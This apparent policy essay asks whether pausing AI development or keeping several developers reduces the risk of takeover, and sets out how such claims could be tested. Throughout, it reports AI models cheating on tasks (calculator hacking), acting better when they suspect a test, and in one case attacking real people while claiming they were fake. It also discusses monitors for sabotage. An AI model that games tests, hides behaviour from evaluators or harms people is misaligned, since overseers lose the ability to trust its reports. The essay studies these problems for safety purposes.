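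Rivals can sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms in a setting where the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low compared with the profits, but if it is high enough, they can sustain a slower pace, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. This is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

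A pause by the leader therefore tends to increase plurality, which helps to prevent one group from seizing power, but it also makes the race closer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with e at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Suppose the leader pauses and learns enough to halve the risk at any given level of precautions, but its lead shrinks to 0.1. If its lead had stayed at 0.5, the risk would have fallen to 25 percent. But the leader now cuts its precautions from 0.5 to 0.1, so the risk falls only to 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent.

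Enforcing a pause can reduce plurality. Someone has to decide who may own large numbers of chips, which training runs to permit and when the pause ends. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect existing companies. If new companies can't get permission to train large models, the few that already have them face less competition. An international agreement could also give a small group of governments control over the most advanced AI. Concentrating control in these ways could reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making it easier for people to seize power.

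Gan's figures also show that the effects of the common rule and of having fewer companies can't simply be added. With three companies, the rule lowers the risk from 75 percent to 6 percent. Without the rule, going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. With the rule, the risk is 6 percent for either number of companies, because they no longer race. If governments could enforce such a rule, they could keep several developers to protect against a seizure of power without making takeover more likely. But they would have to prevent the body that enforces the rule from becoming the dominant power itself.

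## Which claims can be tested, and how

Most of the numerical estimates used to argue for or against delay and plurality come from models whose most important inputs are guesses. Experiments could replace some of those guesses with measurements, but only for claims precise enough to be proved wrong. "Delay is safer" and "plurality is safer" are too vague to test this way, even though broad claims are usually the easiest to refute.

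### Claims that forbid nothing

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, so that people can find out if it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of white swans can prove "all swans are white", but one black swan refutes it. "All birds are white" would be riskier still, since a black bird of any kind would refute it. By this reasoning, "delay is always safer" should be one of the easiest claims in the debate to test.

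The claim that delay is always safer is easy to test, and it fails, for instance, when a developer withholds a hacking model from defenders as well as attackers. The claim that plurality is always safer fails wherever a single out-of-control system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Few people defend either claim in this form. Faced with a counterexample, most would reply that delay or plurality is *generally* safer. Without a specified failure type, mechanism or comparison, this weaker claim is compatible with any outcome. Suppose every developer pauses for two years. If no catastrophe follows, supporters can credit the pause. If one does, they can say the pause was too short, or that the catastrophe would otherwise have come sooner. Opponents can explain away both outcomes just as easily.

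Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis. In his example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dives in to save a child. A follower of Freud could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither counts against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes such theories as open only to confirmation, unlike Einstein's. In 1919 Arthur Eddington measured how much the sun bends the light of distant stars. Einstein's theory and Newton's predicted different amounts, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

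"Safer" also refers to a probability, and one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. A sensible pause can end in disaster and a reckless race can end well. Researchers normally deal with this by repeating the trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p and q, at the usual 5 percent threshold for false positives, they need about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

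cases in each group. The AI Futures Project's illustrative fall in the chance of takeover, from 75 to 40 percent, is enormous. Even so, detecting it would take about 28 worlds that regulated AI and 28 that didn't. There is only one world, and the people in it never see what would have happened without the delay.

The broad claims could still be true. Popper accepted that untestable ideas can be valuable, and that some become testable later. Copernicus's theory yielded no predictions that could have refuted it until astronomers found ways to test it.

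### A form for testable claims

A claim about delay or plurality can be tested if it specifies the type of failure, the conditions, the intervention, the alternative it is compared with, and the minimum change the intervention should make to a given measure.

Each part rules out a bad defense of the claim. Without F, supporters can answer a rise in cyberattacks by pointing to a supposed fall in the risk of takeover. Without C, they can blame any failure on unusual circumstances. Without Y, they can credit X with improvements that would have happened anyway. Without a minimum change d, they can count an effect too small to matter as support.

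Researchers also have to write the claim down before they see the results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways once people were using it. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. One of their advance hypotheses was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that no rate would change, but the results did not support it. The team fixed its predictions before looking at the outcomes, though the test was not perfectly clean because the team had updated its method after the model's release.

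Their worst forecast concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Popper did not object to rescuing a theory in this way if the rescue led to new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune. OpenAI can likewise make its simulation more realistic and see whether the errors shrink. Someone who blames a failed pause on poor management should state what a well-managed pause would achieve and let others check.

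### Three claims and how to test them

The table puts three claims into this form. The starting rates for the first two are assumptions, chosen to show how large a study would have to be.

| Part of the claim | Head start for defenders | Reviewer of different origin | Pause for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure type (F) | Misuse | Takeover, through sabotage that reviewers miss | Takeover, through models that break rules |
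| Conditions (C) | Widely used programs with active maintainers | Reviewers of equal overall skill that flag at most 5% of sound files | Fixed staff and compute |
| Intervention (X) | Maintainers get a hacking model 90 days before its release | A model from another developer reviews the code | 90 days of research on chosen failures, with capability work stopped |
| Comparison (Y) | Maintainers get it on release day | A second copy of the first model reviews the code | Failures that nobody works on |
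| Measure (M) | Share of programs with a flaw that attackers exploit within a year | Share of the first model's missed defects that the reviewer catches | Failures per 100,000 replies |
| Smallest change (d) | 5 points, from 10% to 5% | 15 points, from 25% to 40% | A fall by half |
| Rough sample | 430 programs in each group | 150 missed defects for each of 12 pairs of models | 12 kinds of failure in each group |

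To test the head start, a lottery would decide which programs' maintainers get the model early. This seems fair because Anthropic already has far more suspected flaws than people can review, so some maintainers have to wait anyway. The formula gives 431 programs in each group, which is feasible because Anthropic had sent reports to 680 open-source projects by November 2026.

If attackers exploited flaws in 10 percent of each group, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, so the result would rule out a 5-point benefit and refute the claim. If the early group did 2 points better, the true benefit could lie anywhere from about −2 to 6 points. That result would not refute the claim, but it would give it little support.

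The assumed 10 percent may well be too high, since VulnCheck found only two exploited flaws among 442. If the rates were 2 and 1 percent instead, the study would need about 2,300 programs in each group. Programs also share code, so a repair made for one group can protect the other. Researchers can assign clusters of programs that share a lot of code to the same group, but then each program adds less information. With five programs to a cluster and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, the sample based on the 10 percent assumption has to grow by 40 percent, to about 600 in each group.

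Attackers might also respond to better-defended programs by attacking less protected ones, which would make the head start look more useful than it is. To detect this, researchers could give defenders early access for 20 percent of the programs in some categories of software and 80 percent in others. If attackers switch targets, programs without early access should be attacked more in the 80 percent categories.

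Both groups experience the same 90-day delay, so the study can measure what defenders gain from access but not what attackers would have done with the model 90 days earlier.

To test the reviewers, researchers would hide known defects among files without defects and ask one model to find them. If it misses 10 percent, they would need about 1,500 defects to collect 150 misses. They would then mix those 150 with more files without defects and give them all to both reviewers. The test needs a limit on false alarms because a reviewer could catch every defect by flagging every file.

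If the model from another developer caught 32 percent or fewer, the result would rule out the stated 40 percent. If a second copy did just as well as that model, the result would refute the claim about origin, even if both caught 40 percent. The developer would then have learned that a second look helps but that it doesn't need to buy one elsewhere.

One pair of models can't support a general claim about different origins. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. To estimate uncertainty, Tieman and Markou resampled models instead of pairs. A simpler approach is to use twelve pairs with no model in common. If origin made no difference, the reviewer from another developer would do better in ten or more of the twelve only about 2 percent of the time.

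Tieman and Markou also distinguish how often two models are both wrong from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For code review, the first rate matters more, because a reviewer that misses a defect is no help, whatever its reason for missing it. Studies of matching wrong answers are therefore only indirect evidence about code review.

To test whether safety work during a pause reduces failures, a company would list 24 kinds of failure and randomly choose twelve for its safety staff to work on. At the end of the pause, it would measure the rates of all 24 in the old and new versions of the model, using the same method as Williams and colleagues. The other twelve would show roughly how much the rates would have changed without that work.

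Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 failure rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. If that variation is typical, a test would need about twelve kinds of failure in both the chosen group and the comparison group to detect a halving of the rate. If rates in the chosen group then fell no further than those in the comparison group, the result would refute the claim.

Researchers also need many replies to detect changes in rare failures. To detect whether a failure rate of 35 per 100,000 has halved, they need about 134,000 replies from each version. For a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, they need 2.8 million from each version, more than twice the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed across four releases.

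This study would measure what safety research achieves in 90 days, but not whether achieving it required a pause in capability work. To find that out, companies would have to run the same programme several times with capability work continuing and several times with it paused, which they are unlikely to do soon.

### From the measure to the catastrophe

All three studies use proxies, such as calculator hacking or an exploited flaw in a photo editor, for more serious failures. Researchers can check a proxy against the failure it represents if that failure happens often enough, which is not the case for takeover. In one such check, OpenAI had five models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with those in actual use. Williams and colleagues report that the public conversations gave weaker predictions than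 private ones but were still informative.

Counting failures is also a poor way to find very rare ones. Suppose a company replays 1.3 million conversations and never sees its model try to disable a safeguard. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 430,000. At that rate, a billion replies would include about 2,300 attempts, and even one might cause serious harm.

### Models that suspect a test

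A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. Such suspicion is no longer rare. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

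In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent, a drop of about four-fifths with no change to the model. A pause that only made a model better at spotting tests could therefore produce a larger fall than the third study requires. However, the experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

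The bias can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may fit with peralice's finding, because the added line came close to stating the purpose. If so, researchers can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount.

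Testers can make tests more like real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model before its release, the model suspected a test about as often as it did after release. Replaying works less well for the most serious dangers. A test of whether a model would seize power has to stop it from succeeding, and a capable model could look for signs that it can't do real harm.

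One clear failure in a safety test can refute the claim that a model is safe, while many passes leave the claim open. In July 2026, during a security test at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

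### Whether results carry over

The added line lowered the cheating rate of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2's predecessor, only from 57 to 53 percent. Anyone who had concluded from this that such hints don't matter would have been wrong one release later. The findings of all three studies could likewise fail to hold for later models. For example, a reviewer may catch 40 percent of the defects that today's models miss, but far fewer of those that a stronger model hides on purpose.

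Repeating a study on several generations of models helps show whether a safety method keeps working, particularly if researchers predict each result before the next model exists. Suppose a method developed during a pause cuts failures by 60, 50 and 40 percent in three successive models. If the trend is linear, the reduction in the fourth should be 30 percent. If it is only 5 percent, developers learn that the method is losing effectiveness faster than expected before they rely on it in a fifth model. However, these results cannot rule out a sudden failure in models more capable than any yet tested.

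Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that models' ability to do AI research is getting harder to measure as it grows (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A study that compares models over several years would have to replace its tasks along the way while keeping old and new results comparable.

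### Are narrow tests worth doing?

Critics can fairly say that such studies overlook important risks because they measure only what is easy to test. Showing that one model can find bugs in another's code does little to reassure someone who fears that superintelligent systems will conspire against people. Officials might also mistake a good result on a narrow test for an answer to that broader concern.

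But the broad arguments depend on narrower premises. The case for delaying the release of hacking models depends on defenders using the time to make themselves safer, which the first study tests. The hope that AI can check AI depends on different models missing different things. Gan guesses how productive safety research is, and the third study would replace part of that guess with a measurement, at least for minor failures.

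Failing a test weakens an argument more than passing one strengthens it. Suppose an argument needs four independent premises, each with an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If a good result raises one premise to 95 percent, the combined chance rises only to about 49 percent. If a bad result refutes that premise, the argument fails. Its conclusion could still be true for another reason, but its supporters would have to give that reason.

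Some premises can't be tested yet, such as whether superintelligent systems would keep agreements with each other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where Fist and colleagues work, examined the case for pacing and found good evidence that companies are automating AI research. But it found that the claims that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good response, are difficult to measure and rest more on qualitative argument. IFP still recommends preparing, which seems right because people must often act on claims they can't test.

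### Rules that tie delay to measurements

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. One response is an if-then rule, which imposes no delay now but specifies a measurement that would trigger one. IFP suggests that this could help opposing camps agree, because some of them disagree mainly about how far automation will go. Someone who expects automation to stall gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if it doesn't stall.

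On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a rule based partly on pretraining loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower loss means better prediction. As Anthropic's Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

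A limit on loss is far more specific than "delay is safer", and people can check whether a company has kept to it. But Kaplan warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company held back by a loss limit could put more effort into that stage and produce a more dangerous model with the same loss.

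Other triggers are more closely tied to the danger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Such figures are harder for outsiders to confirm than loss. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Experts could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a company had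 crossed a limit.

Limits also need a margin, because capability keeps growing while people measure it and decide what to do. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If three months pass between a measurement and the resulting pause, that length grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. The limit would therefore have to be set at a little over half the task length considered dangerous.

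Lifting the delay requires evidence too. Suppose the milestone is a monitor that catches at least 99 percent of sabotage attempts. A monitor that catches slightly less than 99 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of catching 299 planted attempts in a row, so a perfect score on 299 would be fairly good evidence that the monitor meets the milestone, provided that real sabotage resembles the planted kind. If the monitor misses one, the test neither establishes nor rules out a 99 percent catch rate. The pause would then end under a rule that lets companies proceed unless the evidence shows danger, but continue under a rule that requires evidence of safety. Governments should decide which rule applies before any company reaches the limit, because afterwards every company will know which rule favors it.
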